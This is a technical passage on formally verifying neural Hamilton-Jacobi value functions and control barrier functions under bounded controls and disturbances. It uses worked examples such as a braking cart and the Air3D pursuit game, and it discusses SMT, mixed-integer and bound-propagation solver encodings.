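The product a · u is ‖a‖‖u‖ times the cosine of the angle between a and u, so over a ball, the u that maximizes it has the largest allowed length and points along a. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, so the same argument applies after substituting u = R^(1/2)w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. This turns a · u into (R^(1/2)a) · w, whose maximum is ‖R^(1/2)a‖.

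A polytope is often given as a list of inequalities, Au ≤ c, as in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023). Converting the inequalities to vertices can take a lot of computation, since a box with m inputs has 2m inequalities but 2^m vertices. Linear programming duality avoids the conversion. If λ ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀλ = a, then a · u = λ · Au ≤ λ · c for every permitted u, and the smallest such λ · c equals the maximum of a · u. The solver can therefore treat λ as an ordinary unknown and show that every control fails by finding a single λ for which λ · c is too small to meet the safety condition.

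A ball has infinitely many extreme points, so a list of corners cannot represent it exactly. Suppose a drone can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any horizontal direction. Allowing 10 m/s² along each of two axes would permit 14.1 m/s² along the diagonal. This overestimate would be safe for a disturbance but not for a control.

Solvers that accept only linear constraints need a polygon in place of the disc. The control's polygon should lie inside the disc, and the disturbance's polygon should contain it. A regular octagon inside the disc understates the control's term by at most 7.6%, and one around the disc overstates the disturbance's term by at most 8.2%. With 16 sides, both bounds are about 2%.

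Some inputs can take only a few values, such as a thruster that is either fully forward or fully reversed. *Asymptotic control theory for a system of linear oscillators* (2013) notes that a set's support function determines its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. Two input sets with the same hull therefore give the same Hamiltonian H, so the thruster has the same H as a motor that can produce every value in between. The extreme points of the hull belong to the original set, so the thruster can apply the control that attains H.

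### Limits that vary and inputs that enter indirectly

The proof applies to each state separately, so the input set can depend on the state. If an engine's maximum force depends on speed, ū(x) replaces ū in the formula. Writing u = ū(x)w, with w between −1 and 1, moves the limit into G(x) and leaves a box with constant bounds. The solver must be able to handle the function ū(x), and ū(x) should vary smoothly enough that the equations of motion still have a unique solution. Limits can also change with time. *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017) simulates two vehicles chasing an evader, with the pursuers' limits shrinking over time. A query about such a system needs time as an additional unknown.

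If the exact dependence on the state is too complicated, a bound can replace it. Enlarging the control set can only raise H, and enlarging the disturbance set can only lower it. Sutavani and Vaidya use this fact for ellipsoidal input sets whose effect varies with the state. They enclose the effect between a smaller and a larger constant ellipsoid, which gives one Hamiltonian above the true one and one below it. The corresponding value functions lie above and below the true V. For a safety proof, the useful version takes the smaller ellipsoid for the control and the larger one for the disturbance.

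Brakes take time to engage. A model can include this rate limit by treating the input u as a state and its rate of change w as the new input. For the cart, this adds a third state, with u' = w and |w| ≤ 1. Suppose x2 = −1 and the brakes start at u = 0. Under the worst disturbance, the cart travels 1.08 while the brakes ramp up, and is still moving at speed 1 when they reach full strength. It travels another 1 before stopping, so the stopping distance is 2.08, compared with 1 if the brakes engaged instantly.

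The limit |u| ≤ 1 now applies to a state. One way to enforce it is to forbid w from pushing u past its limit, but then the set of permitted w changes abruptly at u = 1. Another is to let u exceed 1 and use its clipped value, the nearest number between −1 and 1, in the equation for x2. This keeps the dynamics continuous, and ReLUs can encode the clipping exactly.

Bansal and Tomlin's narrow-passage problem uses this construction for a car. The steering angle is a state and the steering rate is an input, so the tangent of the steering angle appears in the drift term and the system is affine in its inputs.

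**Monotone functions.** If the steering angle δ is the input, the car's heading changes at the rate v·tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed and L is the length of the car. The tangent increases between −90° and 90°, so z = tan(δ) covers the interval from −tan(δ̄) to tan(δ̄), where δ̄ is the largest steering angle. With z as the input, the system is affine in its input, and the steering contributes |p3|·v·tan(δ̄)/L to H, where p3 is the derivative of V with respect to heading. *HJRNO* (2025) similarly uses curvature, scaled by the speed, instead of the turning rate as the control for one of its vehicles.

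Replacing tan(δ) with δ would be simpler, but it understates the turning rate by 9% at δ = 30°. This error is acceptable for the controller's own car but unsafe for an opponent's.

An input can also enter several equations through different functions. For example, a boat that moves at speed v and can instantly choose any heading u has velocity (v·cos u, v·sin u). The endpoints −π and π are the same heading, which is usually not the best choice, but the Hamiltonian is still simple because the possible velocities form a circle with support function v‖p‖. If the range of headings is restricted, the best choice may lie inside the range or at an end, so checking only the ends is not enough. Checking only extreme values can also fail when inputs multiply each other.

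*Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions* (Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) includes a boat model in which a single disturbance w, between −0.1 and 0.1, is added to both velocity components. The worst-case w contributes −0.1|p1 + p2| to H. Treating it as two independent disturbances gives −0.1(|p1| + |p2|), which is safe but more pessimistic when p1 and p2 have opposite signs. For p1 = 1 and p2 = −1, the shared disturbance has no effect on V, while two independent ones could lower it at a rate of 0.2.

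Model errors can also be treated as disturbances. If the true rate of change of state i differs from the model by at most ε_i, subtracting Σ ε_i|p_i| from H covers the error. *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* suggests doing a version of this by raising the evader's limit to account for the error from linearising the dynamics.

### Two aircraft

Air3D is a standard test problem, which Givens and colleagues credit to Mitchell and colleagues. An evader and a pursuer fly in a plane at constant speeds v_e and v_p. The state is the pursuer's position as seen from the evader, with x1 measured forwards and x2 sideways, together with the difference x3 between their headings. Each aircraft controls only its turning rate, ω_e or ω_p, which must lie between −ω̄ and ω̄. They collide if the distance between them is at most β, so g = √(x1² + x2²) − β. The dynamics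 are

x1' = −v_e + v_p·cos x3 + ω_e·x2
x2' = v_p·sin x3 − ω_e·x1
x3' = ω_p − ω_e.

When the evader turns, the pursuer's position rotates in the evader's frame, which is why ω_e appears in all three equations. Collecting the terms of p · f that contain each input gives

p · f = p1(−v_e + v_p·cos x3) + p2·v_p·sin x3 + ω_e(p1·x2 − p2·x1 − p3) + ω_p·p3.

The evader maximises and the pursuer minimises, so

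H = p1(−v_e + v_p·cos x3) + p2·v_p·sin x3 + ω̄|p1·x2 − p2·x1 − p3| − ω̄|p3|.

The DeepReach paper prints this formula with the signs of the last two terms reversed and without the absolute value on p3. This contradicts the paper's definition of H, in which the control maximises and the disturbance minimises. The learned unsafe set matched the reference solution to within 0.43% of volume, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula, but anyone who copied it into a solver query could certify a faulty network. For example, suppose the network's gradient at the state (0, 0.5, π/2) is (0.4, 0.9, 0.2), with the paper's values v_e = v_p = 0.75 and ω̄ = 3. The drift contributes 0.375, the evader's term is 0 and the pursuer's is −0.6, so H = −0.225 and the state is a counterexample, whereas the printed formula gives 0.975.

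The 2005 game also has a six-dimensional version, Air6D, in which each aircraft has its own position and heading. If x3 and x6 are the headings of the pursuer and the evader, the input terms are ω̄|p6| − ω̄|p3|. These are easier to bound than the products of gradient and position in Air3D, but the solver has to cover three more dimensions.

*HJ-Gauss* (2026) applies the same derivation to a game between two rockets, whose controls lie between −1 and 1. The evader's control has the coefficient p2·x − p3 and the pursuer's has p1·x + p3, where x is one of the relative coordinates. Both coefficients contain p3, but each multiplies only one player's control, so the maximum and the minimum can still be computed separately.

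If the pursuer's true maximum turn rate exceeds the modelled one by Δ, the closed form shows that the true H is lower by Δ|p3|. Givens and colleagues prove that a learned function whose residual is at most −ε remains a subsolution if the true and modelled Hamiltonians differ by at most ε. In tests, they raised the pursuer's speed by a fraction M and lowered the evader's by the same fraction. By the closed form, this changes H by at most v·M(|p1| + √(p1² + p2²)) when both aircraft have speed v. Collision rates stayed roughly constant until M reached about ε, and then rose.

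### Where the best control jumps

The Hamiltonian contains |a_i|, where a_i = (Gᵀp)_i, and the best control is ū_i times the sign of a_i. The states where a_i = 0 form the switching surface for control i. On this surface, u_i has no immediate effect on V, so every value of u_i is equally good. The best control switches from one limit to the other across the surface.

H is continuous across the surface a_i = 0. Choosing the wrong limit for u_i worsens the rate of V by 2ū_i|a_i|, which is small near the surface. In Air3D with ω̄ = 3, turning the wrong way where a = 0.01 worsens it by 0.06. The proof does not require the network's gradient to match that of the true V, because both H and the control are computed from the network's gradient.

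Because of the jump, a controller that uses the network and recomputes the sign at fixed intervals can flip between its limits near the surface, which wears out actuators and excites vibrations that the model leaves out. The jump also violates a common assumption in safety theorems. For example, the guarantee that Agrawal and Panagou (2021) prove in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* applies to controllers that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the control changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state.

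A more conservative value function allows a smoother control. For the cart candidate x1 − k·x2² with x2 < 0, the rate is nonnegative whenever u ≥ 0.5 + 1/(2k). With k = 1, which gives the exact value function, only u = 1 satisfies this, while k = 2 allows any u from 0.75 to 1.

In Air3D, the switching surface explains why a smooth network has difficulty when the aircraft face each other. Suppose the pursuer is straight ahead and flying towards the evader, so x2 = 0 and x3 = π. Turning left and turning right are equally good by symmetry. If a differentiable candidate gives mirror-image states the same value, then p2 = p3 = 0 here. Both input terms vanish, and with equal speeds H = −2v·p1. A pursuer farther ahead is less dangerous, so p1 is normally positive and H is negative. The candidate's boundary between safe and unsafe states must cross the line x2 = 0, x3 = π somewhere, and at that point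 it fails to show that the evader can stay safe, whatever its maximum turn rate.

The true V avoids this because it has a kink. It is the larger of two smooth functions, one for turning left and one for turning right, and each has a nonzero coefficient for the evader's turn. A differentiable network would have to break the symmetry, for instance by always favoring a left turn, which would mark more states as unsafe.

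### Certificates designed without input limits

A control barrier function is a function h for which the controller must keep the state in the set where h ≥ 0. The usual condition requires the controller to keep the time derivative of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, this is the condition H ≥ 0 with h in place of V. Many control barrier functions come from methods that assume unbounded controls.

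If u can take any value, the support function of U is infinite unless a = 0. A large enough control can then make the rate positive wherever the control affects it, so the condition needs checking only where Gᵀp = 0. For smooth barrier functions and systems without a disturbance, Zhang and colleagues give the resulting query, which searches for an x with h(x) = 0, Gᵀp = 0 and p · f0 < 0.

For the cart with unlimited braking, every candidate x1 − k·x2² with k > 0 passes, because the control affects its rate whenever x2 < 0. With k = 0.001, the candidate implies that a cart with speed 1 can stop within a distance of 0.001, which requires a u of at least 500.5 by the formula above. The distance function g = x1 fails even with unlimited braking, because its gradient (1, 0) gives Gᵀp = 0, so its rate is x2 regardless of u.

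Kinks need care even when the inputs have no limits. Zhang and colleagues consider the system

x1' = x1 + u, x2' = −x1 + 5·x2

and the function h = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, which a small ReLU network can represent exactly. Wherever h has a gradient, its first component is 1 or −1, so the control always has an effect and the smooth query finds no counterexample. But consider the corner (0, 1). Just to the right of it, keeping h from falling requires u to be at most about −5, and just to the left it requires u to be at least about 5. No single control satisfies both at the corner, and x2 keeps growing until the state leaves the set.

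At this kink, h is the smallest of four linear functions and the controller has to protect all of them, whereas in Air3D, V is the larger of two functions and the evader needs to protect only one. The viscosity conditions also differ between the two kinks. A smooth function with gradient (0, −1) touches h from above at the corner, and its rate there is −5 for every u. No smooth function touches the Air3D kink from above, so a lower bound on the true value has no further condition to satisfy there.

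With input limits, a controller may be unable to stay in a set that looks safe. Agrawal and Panagou give the example x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, where the state must stay at or below 2. With g = 2 − x, the gradient is −1, and the maximum of g' over u is H = 1 − x. At x = 2 this is −1, so x keeps rising even with u = −1. The same happens from any x above 1, so the largest set the controller can stay in is x ≤ 1.

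Their method for finding such a set starts from a barrier function h that fails and defines

h1(x) = min over u in U of (rate of h under u + α(h)).

The minimum here is over the control, so h1 describes what happens under the controller's worst choice. Where h = 0 and h1 ≥ 0, h cannot fall under any permitted control, so the controller can keep h nonnegative by keeping h1 nonnegative. If the control limits prevent this too, the same step applied to h1 gives h2, and so on. The process succeeds when the controller can keep the last function nonnegative on the remaining states.

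In the example, let α(h) = c·h for a positive number c. Then h1 = −x − 1 + c(2 − x), which is nonnegative when x ≤ (2c − 1)/(c + 1). With c = 1, the method certifies x ≤ 0.5, which is correct but too conservative. With c = 2, it gives the exact answer, x ≤ 1. With c = 3, it gives x ≤ 1.25, but the controller cannot keep h1 nonnegative there, so another step is necessary. The result depends on c, which the user has to choose.

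Agrawal and Panagou also treat a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. The gap in metres must be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second, and that car can brake at no more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 2.45 m/s². Full braking therefore lowers the required gap by about 1.8 · 2.45 ≈ 4.4 metres every second. If the gap is at its minimum and is closing faster than that, the car will violate the requirement even under full braking, assuming air and rolling resistance are negligible.

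The correction has the same form as the cart's stopping distance. When the closing speed e exceeds 4.4 m/s, the car needs an additional gap of (e − 4.4)²/(2 · 2.45) metres, or about 23 metres at 15 m/s. Agrawal and Panagou instead apply their construction twice, with functions α that they describe as arbitrary.

Higher-order barrier functions raise a separate problem. In the cruise-control example, braking affects h directly, but for the cart with h = x1 it affects only the second derivative. Higher-order methods therefore place conditions on that derivative. Yaghoubi and colleagues study the system x1' = x2 + w, x2' = u with h = x1² − 1, where w is a disturbance. Their condition contains

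2w² + 4(x1 + x2)w,

which is quadratic in w. When x1 + x2 = 0, the worst disturbance is w = 0, in the middle of any symmetric range. Checking only the ends would overstate the minimum by 2w̄², where w̄ is the limit on w. Their condition also holds w constant over time, since a changing disturbance would add another term, 2·x1·w'. The HJI condition uses only first derivatives of V, so for dynamics that are affine in the disturbance its worst case is always at an extreme point.

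## Writing the reduced condition for a solver

Once extreme values have replaced the inputs, the counterexample query contains only the state x, the time remaining τ and quantities that depend on them. A candidate W fails wherever ∂W/∂τ exceeds the Hamiltonian. With control limits |u_i| ≤ ū_i and disturbance limits |d_j| ≤ d̄_j, the solver therefore searches for an x and a τ with

∂W/∂τ − p · f0 − Σ ū_i|a_i| + Σ d̄_j|b_j| > 0,

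where p is the gradient of W, a = Gᵀp and b = Eᵀp. If W does not depend on time, the first term is 0. The control terms carry a minus sign and the disturbance terms a plus sign, so their absolute values split into cases in opposite ways.

### "And" for the control, "or" for the disturbance

The absolute value |z| is the larger of z and −z. Take one control and one disturbance, and let r stand for the rest of the left-hand side. Then

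r + d̄|b| > 0 means r + d̄b > 0 or r − d̄b > 0,

r − ū|a| > 0 means r − ūa > 0 and r + ūa > 0.

The disturbance gives a disjunction (an "or") because one sign that breaks the condition is enough, while the control gives a conjunction (an "and") because it fails only if both of its signs fail.

A disjunction splits into independent queries. One computer can search with d at its upper limit while another searches with d at its lower limit. W passes if neither search finds a solution, and a solution from either one is a real counterexample. Alternatively, the query can keep d as an unknown between its limits, but it then contains a product of d and the gradient.

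A conjunction does not split this way, because both inequalities must hold at the same state. Suppose the cart has a second wall at x1 = 4, and W is the smaller of the two distances to the walls, each reduced by x2² when the cart is heading for that wall. A cart heading left has to brake with u = 1, and a cart heading right with u = −1. A search for states where u = 1 fails returns states where the cart is heading right, and a search for states where u = −1 fails returns states where it is heading left. W is still valid, because no state is in both groups.

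### A copy of the disturbance for every control

Some machines have a finite list of controls, u_1 to u_N, such as the settings of a thruster. The query then needs no formula for the best control and works for any dynamics f. It searches for one state x, one time τ and N disturbances d_1 to d_N such that

∂W/∂τ > p · f(x, u_n, d_n) for every n from 1 to N.

Each control has its own copy of d because the disturbance can depend on the control. In the earlier system x' = (u − d)² − 0.5, with the candidate W = x and only the settings u = −1 and u = 1, the copies d_1 = −1 and d_2 = 1 make W change at a rate of −0.5 under both controls. No single d makes both rates negative.

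If u and d appear in separate terms, the worst d is the same for every control, so one copy of d is enough. The table gives the size of each encoding for m controls and k disturbances with separate limits.

| Encoding | Inequalities | Extra unknowns | With m = 4, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of corners | 2^m · 2^k | None | 128 inequalities |
| One copy of d per control corner | 2^m | k · 2^m | 16 inequalities, 48 unknowns |
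| One shared d | 2^m | k | 16 inequalities, 3 unknowns |
| Absolute values | 1 | None | 7 absolute values |

The smallest formula is not always the fastest to solve. In the cart's query, a and b both equal p2, so the inputs contribute |p2| − 0.5|p2|. Over a box where p2 lies between 1 and 2, a solver that bounds each term separately gets a range from 0 to 1.5, although the true range is 0.5 to 1. The corner pair u = 1, d = −0.5 avoids this, because adding the inputs before multiplying leaves only 0.5·p2.

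### The query for the faulty cart

The candidate W = x1 − 0.75·x2² for x2 < 0 has the gradient (1, −1.5·x2), so its rate of change is x2 − 1.5·x2·(u + d). Over positions from 0 to 2 and velocities from −1 to −0.1, the full query with every pair of corners is: find x1 and x2 in that region such that

(x2 − 1.5·x2·(1 + 0.5) < 0 or x2 − 1.5·x2·(1 − 0.5) < 0) and

(x2 − 1.5·x2·(−1 + 0.5) < 0 or x2 − 1.5·x2·(−1 − 0.5) < 0).

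The first line covers u = 1 and the second covers u = −1. Simplifying gives

(−1.25·x2 < 0 or 0.25·x2 < 0) and (1.75·x2 < 0 or 3.25·x2 < 0).

Since x2 is negative, 0.25·x2 < 0, which makes the first line true. Either inequality makes the second line true, so every state in the region is a counterexample. For the exact function x1 − x2², the two rates in the first line become −2·x2 and 0. Neither is negative, so the query has no solution.

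Using the wrong connective causes a different error for each player. If "and" replaces the "or" in the first line, the faulty candidate passes, because −1.25·x2 is positive. If "or" replaces the "and" between the lines, the query rejects the exact function, because u = −1 fails everywhere.

### SMT and mixed-integer encodings

SMT solvers accept the formula almost as written, with nested minima and maxima or with one case for each sign. Solanki and colleagues, in their work on value functions from reinforcement learning, put both endpoints of the control into a dReal query for a double integrator. The network had two layers of 40 sine units, and the region covered positions and velocities from −2.5 to 2.5. The solver proved that the residual stays between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout the region. Because the query bounds the residual from both sides, the same control produces an "or" in one half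 and an "and" in the other. A safety proof needs only the half that keeps W from overestimating safety.

For systems without a formula for the best control, Solanki and colleagues suggest leaving u as an ordinary unknown. This is sound but very strict. In the double integrator, the residual would have to stay within 0.1 of zero for every u from −1 to 1. Over that range the term p2·u varies by 2|p2|, and the residual can vary by at most 0.2, so the query would reject any network for which |p2| exceeds 0.1 at any state.

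In a mixed-integer program, the control terms are the cheap ones. A continuous unknown t_i replaces |a_i|, with the constraints t_i ≥ a_i and t_i ≥ −a_i. A larger t_i only makes the violation harder to reach, so the solver gains nothing by setting it above |a_i|. A disturbance term needs an unknown s_j that is at most |b_j|. This is a choice between two ranges and takes a binary variable β_j:

s_j ≤ b_j + 2M·β_j and s_j ≤ −b_j + 2M·(1 − β_j),

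where M is a known bound on |b_j|.

The gradient causes more trouble than the absolute values, because the query multiplies it by the dynamics. In a ReLU network the gradient depends on which units are active. If f0 is piecewise linear, the program can still compute p · f0 exactly by passing the vector f0(x) through the network's layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by its weights and sets the entries of inactive units to zero. Zeroing an entry z between l and h means computing y = b·z for a binary b, which four linear constraints express:

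l·b ≤ y ≤ h·b and z − h·(1 − b) ≤ y ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

Each column of G and E needs its own pass, so a system with four controls and three disturbances needs seven passes for these columns and eight in total. If the dynamics contain sines or products of states, the program cannot encode them exactly and needs piecewise linear approximations with proven error bounds. The mixed-integer program of Yang and colleagues uses discrete time steps rather than continuous time.

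Zhang and colleagues' exact verifier for ReLU barrier functions avoids the binaries by listing the regions in which the set of active units, and therefore p, is constant. The main unknowns in the remaining query are x and one nonnegative multiplier for each control limit. When the control set is a box, these multipliers replace t_i, because two nonnegative numbers whose difference is a_i have a sum of at least |a_i|. The method then solves a nonlinear program for each region that intersects the boundary of the safe set, and another for each place where such regions meet.

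### One control per cell

A branch-and-bound verifier cuts the region into cells and proves the positive statement, that the Hamiltonian is large enough throughout each cell. "And" and "or" swap places relative to the negated condition, because at each state some control must work against all disturbances.

To prove this with linear bounds, the verifier needs a linear function that lies below ū|a| on the whole cell. For any λ between −1 and 1, |a| ≥ λa, so λūa is such a function when a is linear. This bound is also the contribution of the constant control u = λū, so bounding the control term from below means choosing one control for the whole cell. This is sound because the controller can do at least as well as any fixed control.

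Fixing u_i at its optimal extreme value loses nothing in a cell where a_i keeps its sign. If the switching surface a_i = 0 cuts the cell, that value is wrong on one side and loses 2ū_i|a_i| there. Setting u_i = 0 in such a cell loses ū_i|a_i| on both sides.

Smaller cells reduce the loss, but many may be needed. Suppose ū = 3, a changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the Hamiltonian exceeds its required value by 0.1. If the verifier picks the sign of a at the centre of each cell, |a| on the wrong side is at most about half the cell's width, so cells on the surface a = 0 must be narrower than about 0.033. A flat surface across a cube of side 2 crosses about 3,600 such cells in three dimensions and about 780 million in six. Splitting on the sign of a_i avoids the loss, because |a_i| is linear in a_i on each side of zero. Li and colleagues describe extensions of α,β-CROWN that split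 the range of a nonlinear operator in this way.

Products of the gradient and the dynamics also need linear bounds. If y lies between l and h, and z between l' and h', then (y − l)(z − l') ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

yz ≥ l'·y + l·z − l·l'.

A second bound follows from (h − y)(h' − z) ≥ 0. These are McCormick's bounds, and the better of the two is within a quarter of (h − l)(h' − l') of the product. Halving both ranges divides this error by four, whereas halving a cell only halves the loss from a fixed control. Near a switching surface, fixing the control can therefore require more splitting than bounding the products does.

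For barrier functions, Li and colleagues take the maximum of the rate over the vertices of U and add αh, with α > 0. They require the result to be at least 0 or h to be below 0. They include the second alternative because the tool works on boxes, while the condition matters only where h ≥ 0. The tool can evaluate the maximum as a single operator or treat the vertices as a list of conditions joined by "or". With the list, a cell passes as soon as the lower bound of any one condition is positive, which again means one control per cell.

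Their barrier formulation has no disturbance, and adding one requires care. The tool accepts "and" and "or" in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses that must all hold, each an "or" of inequalities. The statement "some control corner works against every disturbance corner" becomes one clause for every way of assigning a disturbance corner to each control corner. With m controls and k disturbances, that makes (2^k)^(2^m) clauses, or 256 for two of each. Each clause corresponds to one choice of values for the copies of d. If the control and disturbance enter in separate terms, the order of the quantifiers does not matter and 2^k clauses are enough, one for each disturbance corner.

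Li and colleagues' query for stability under disturbances assumes a fixed controller and treats the disturbance d as an extra input, so the cells cover x and d together. If the query also took the maximum over control vertices, the control chosen in each cell could depend on d. The combined query would be sound for systems that satisfy Isaacs' condition but unsound in general.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) presents a verifier for networks with tanh and other smooth units. It removes the control one input at a time by bounding each a_j between two linear functions on a cell and comparing the endpoints of u_j. If a_j lies between v and w, and u_j between a negative lower limit and a positive upper limit, a sound lower bound on the best contribution is the larger of w times the lower limit and v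 times the upper limit. Using v in both places would be unsound: if a_j lies between −1 and 0 and |u_j| ≤ 1, it would give a bound of 1, although the true value can be 0. The verifier then combines everything into one linear function per cell, which again amounts to one fixed control.

### Strictness, tolerance and margin

The condition allows the Hamiltonian to equal ∂W/∂τ, so a violation is a strict inequality. Mixed-integer programs have only non-strict constraints, while α,β-CROWN's interface takes only strict ones. The user therefore has to choose between a slightly stronger and a slightly weaker condition.

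For the cart candidates x1 − k·x2² with x2 < 0, the left-hand side of the violation formula is (1 − k)|x2|. A query for states where it is at least 0 tests a stronger condition than necessary and rejects the exact function, k = 1, for which the expression is 0 everywhere. A query for states where it is at least 0.01 accepts the exact function, but for speeds up to 1 it also accepts k = 0.995. That candidate labels a cart with speed 1 as safe at a distance just over 0.995, from which the cart can hit the wall at a speed of about 0.07.

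Small allowances can also accumulate over time. One stability example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial requires an expression to be below 10^-6 instead of 0. If a safety query allowed W to fall at 10^-6 per second, W could fall by 0.0036 in an hour.

The tolerance δ of an SMT solver does not weaken a certified bound, because "unsat" is exact. The bound of 0.1 that Solanki and colleagues certified with δ = 10^-8 needs no correction for δ, although they claim it only "within precision δ". The tolerances of mixed-integer solvers, typically around 10^-6, also enlarge the set of solutions, so they can cause false alarms but not false proofs. Rounding errors within the solver can cause either.

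A solver can prove a candidate only if the candidate's margin exceeds the solver's tolerance. In branch-and-bound, the margin must also exceed the errors from relaxing the products and fixing the controls in the smallest cells the tool can handle. Vertovec and colleagues found that cells had to be smallest where the barrier condition or the network's value was close to zero and could stay large elsewhere. Training can create this margin. Li and colleagues use the verifier's lower bound as a training objective. They can do this because the bound is differentiable in the network's weights. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

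### Sizes and times

Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal on identical tanh networks, using a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. For two networks with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on a third network of that size and on one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, for which their method took 25 and 145 seconds.

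They give no dReal time for two more networks, probably those for the two benchmarks that include a control input. One, with layers of 64, 64 and 8 units, took 5.9 seconds and 4,608 cells. The other, with two layers of 64, took 36 minutes and three million cells. Running times for networks of the same size differed by a factor of more than a thousand, so the system and the shape of the function can matter far more than the number of units.

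The exact method of Zhang and colleagues shows a similar pattern. For a system with two state variables and no control, it verified a single layer of 1,024 ReLU units in 108 seconds, while dReal could not finish 64 units in three hours. For an aircraft with three state variables that steers around an obstacle, one layer of 128 units took 185 seconds, and two layers of 64 units took 3.3 hours. For a spacecraft with six state variables, three layers of 32 units took 3.9 hours. Listing the regions where the set of active units is constant took nearly all of the 3.3 hours for the aircraft, and the spacecraft network had 207,405 such regions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of state variables affects the running time most.

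These figures can't be used to rank the two methods, because the systems, hardware and activation functions differ. In *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also replace the enumeration of regions with linear bounds on the dynamics and the gradient, for ReLU networks with bounded controls. For smooth networks, the gradient bounds may be the bottleneck. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual linear relaxations of the gradient are too loose, and propose LightCROWN, which computes tighter bounds from the known shapes of functions such as tanh.

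## Queries for time-varying reachable tubes

The equation ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x, p)} has an equivalent form that splits more easily into solver queries, the HJI variational inequality:

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, p), V − g(x)} = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

The larger of two numbers is zero when neither is positive and at least one is zero. So at every state and time, ∂V/∂τ ≤ H and V ≤ g, and at least one of the two is an equality. Givens and colleagues call the first inequality the differential branch and the second the obstacle branch.

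When the cart is at x1 = 1.5, x2 = −1 with one second left, the obstacle branch is slack because V = 0.75 is less than g = 1.5. The gradient of V is (1, 1), so H = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which equals ∂V/∂τ. If the cart instead moves away from the wall at speed 1, V equals g, and the differential branch is slack because ∂V/∂τ = 0 and H = 1.

### Three queries over state and time

A candidate W(τ, x) that satisfies both inequalities, without the requirement that one be an equality, is a subsolution. To prove that W is a subsolution on a region X up to a time T, the solver must find no solution to any of these queries:

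- Initial condition: an x in X with W(0, x) > g(x).
- Obstacle branch: an x in X and a τ in [0, T] with W(τ, x) > g(x).
- Differential branch: an x in X and a τ in [0, T] with ∂W/∂τ > H(x, ∇W).

The obstacle query at τ = 0 already covers the initial condition. A separate query is useful when W must also be at least g at τ = 0. The solver treats τ as an ordinary unknown, which adds one dimension to the search, so the search for Air3D has four dimensions.

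Checking only the differential branch is not enough. For the cart, let W = x1 + x2·τ + τ²/4 for all τ. This function equals g at τ = 0 and satisfies the differential branch with equality everywhere. At x1 = 0.5, x2 = −1 and τ = 6, W is 3.5, but the cart needs a distance of 1 to stop and is only 0.5 from the wall. The value 3.5 is the cart's position after six seconds, when it has driven through the wall, turned round and come back. The obstacle query detects the error at this state because g is only 0.5 there. By contrast, g itself passes the first two queries but fails the differential one whenever the cart is heading for the wall.

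A solver can also check ∂W/∂τ ≤ min{0, H} together with the initial condition. W then starts at or below g and never rises with τ, so the obstacle branch needs no query. However, this check rejects some valid candidates. For the system x' = 1, which always moves away from a wall at x = 0, the candidate W = x − 1 + τ/2 is a subsolution up to τ = 2 but fails the check because it rises with τ.

For a safety proof, the differential branch matters only at states classified as safe, where W > 0, so the query can include that condition as a constraint. This shrinks the search. In Air3D, it also excludes the point where the two aircraft coincide, at which g = √(x1² + x2²) − β has no gradient.

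### Two conditions that hold by construction

Givens and colleagues give their network the form

W(τ, x) = g(x) − τ · softplus(N(τ, x)),

where N is the output of an ordinary network and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which is positive for every z. At τ = 0 the second term vanishes and W equals g. At any later τ, W is below g. The initial condition and the obstacle branch therefore hold whatever the weights are, and only the differential query remains. An older form, g + τN, guarantees only the initial condition. When Givens and colleagues added the softplus form to DeepReach on Air3D and changed nothing else, the share of states where the learned value was at or below the true one rose from 66% to 91%, and collisions fell from 4.6% to 1.9%.

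The remaining query becomes more complicated because the gradient of W contains the gradient of g and a product of τ with the derivatives of N. A mixed-integer program cannot encode this gradient exactly, although dReal and α,β-CROWN accept such terms. W also cannot equal g when τ > 0, while the true V equals g at many states, including every state in which the cart is moving away from the wall. The difference between W and g can be small, for example 0.0067·τ when N = −5. Replacing softplus(N) with max(0, N) would allow W to equal g, but it would give W a kink.

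*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) uses the same form with four outputs and takes the largest. The maximum of several subsolutions is also a subsolution, because the controller can follow whichever output is largest at the current state. This would help when two aircraft face each other, since one output could represent turning left and another turning right.

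The average of two subsolutions may not be a subsolution. Suppose one output has derivative +a with respect to heading and the other has −a. Turning adds a positive term to the Hamiltonian of each, but the averaged derivative is zero, so this term disappears. In tests by Jang and Xiao, the maximum of the outputs labelled only 0.03% more grid cells as safe than the best single output, so they attribute the benefit of using four outputs to training.

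### Why one inequality is enough

Suppose W is smooth and satisfies the three conditions. As the state moves and the clock runs down, W changes at the rate

R = ∇W · f(x, u, d) − ∂W/∂τ.

The differential branch gives the controller some u for which R is at least 0 against every d. Suppose the controller holds this u for a short time h. The state moves only a little, so R stays above −η whatever the disturbance does, where η shrinks to zero with h. The controller then picks a new u for its new state and repeats. W falls by at most ηT over the whole horizon. Since g is never below W, g along the path is at least W(τ, x) − ηT. This bound approaches W(τ, x) as h shrinks, so V(τ, x) ≥ W(τ, x).

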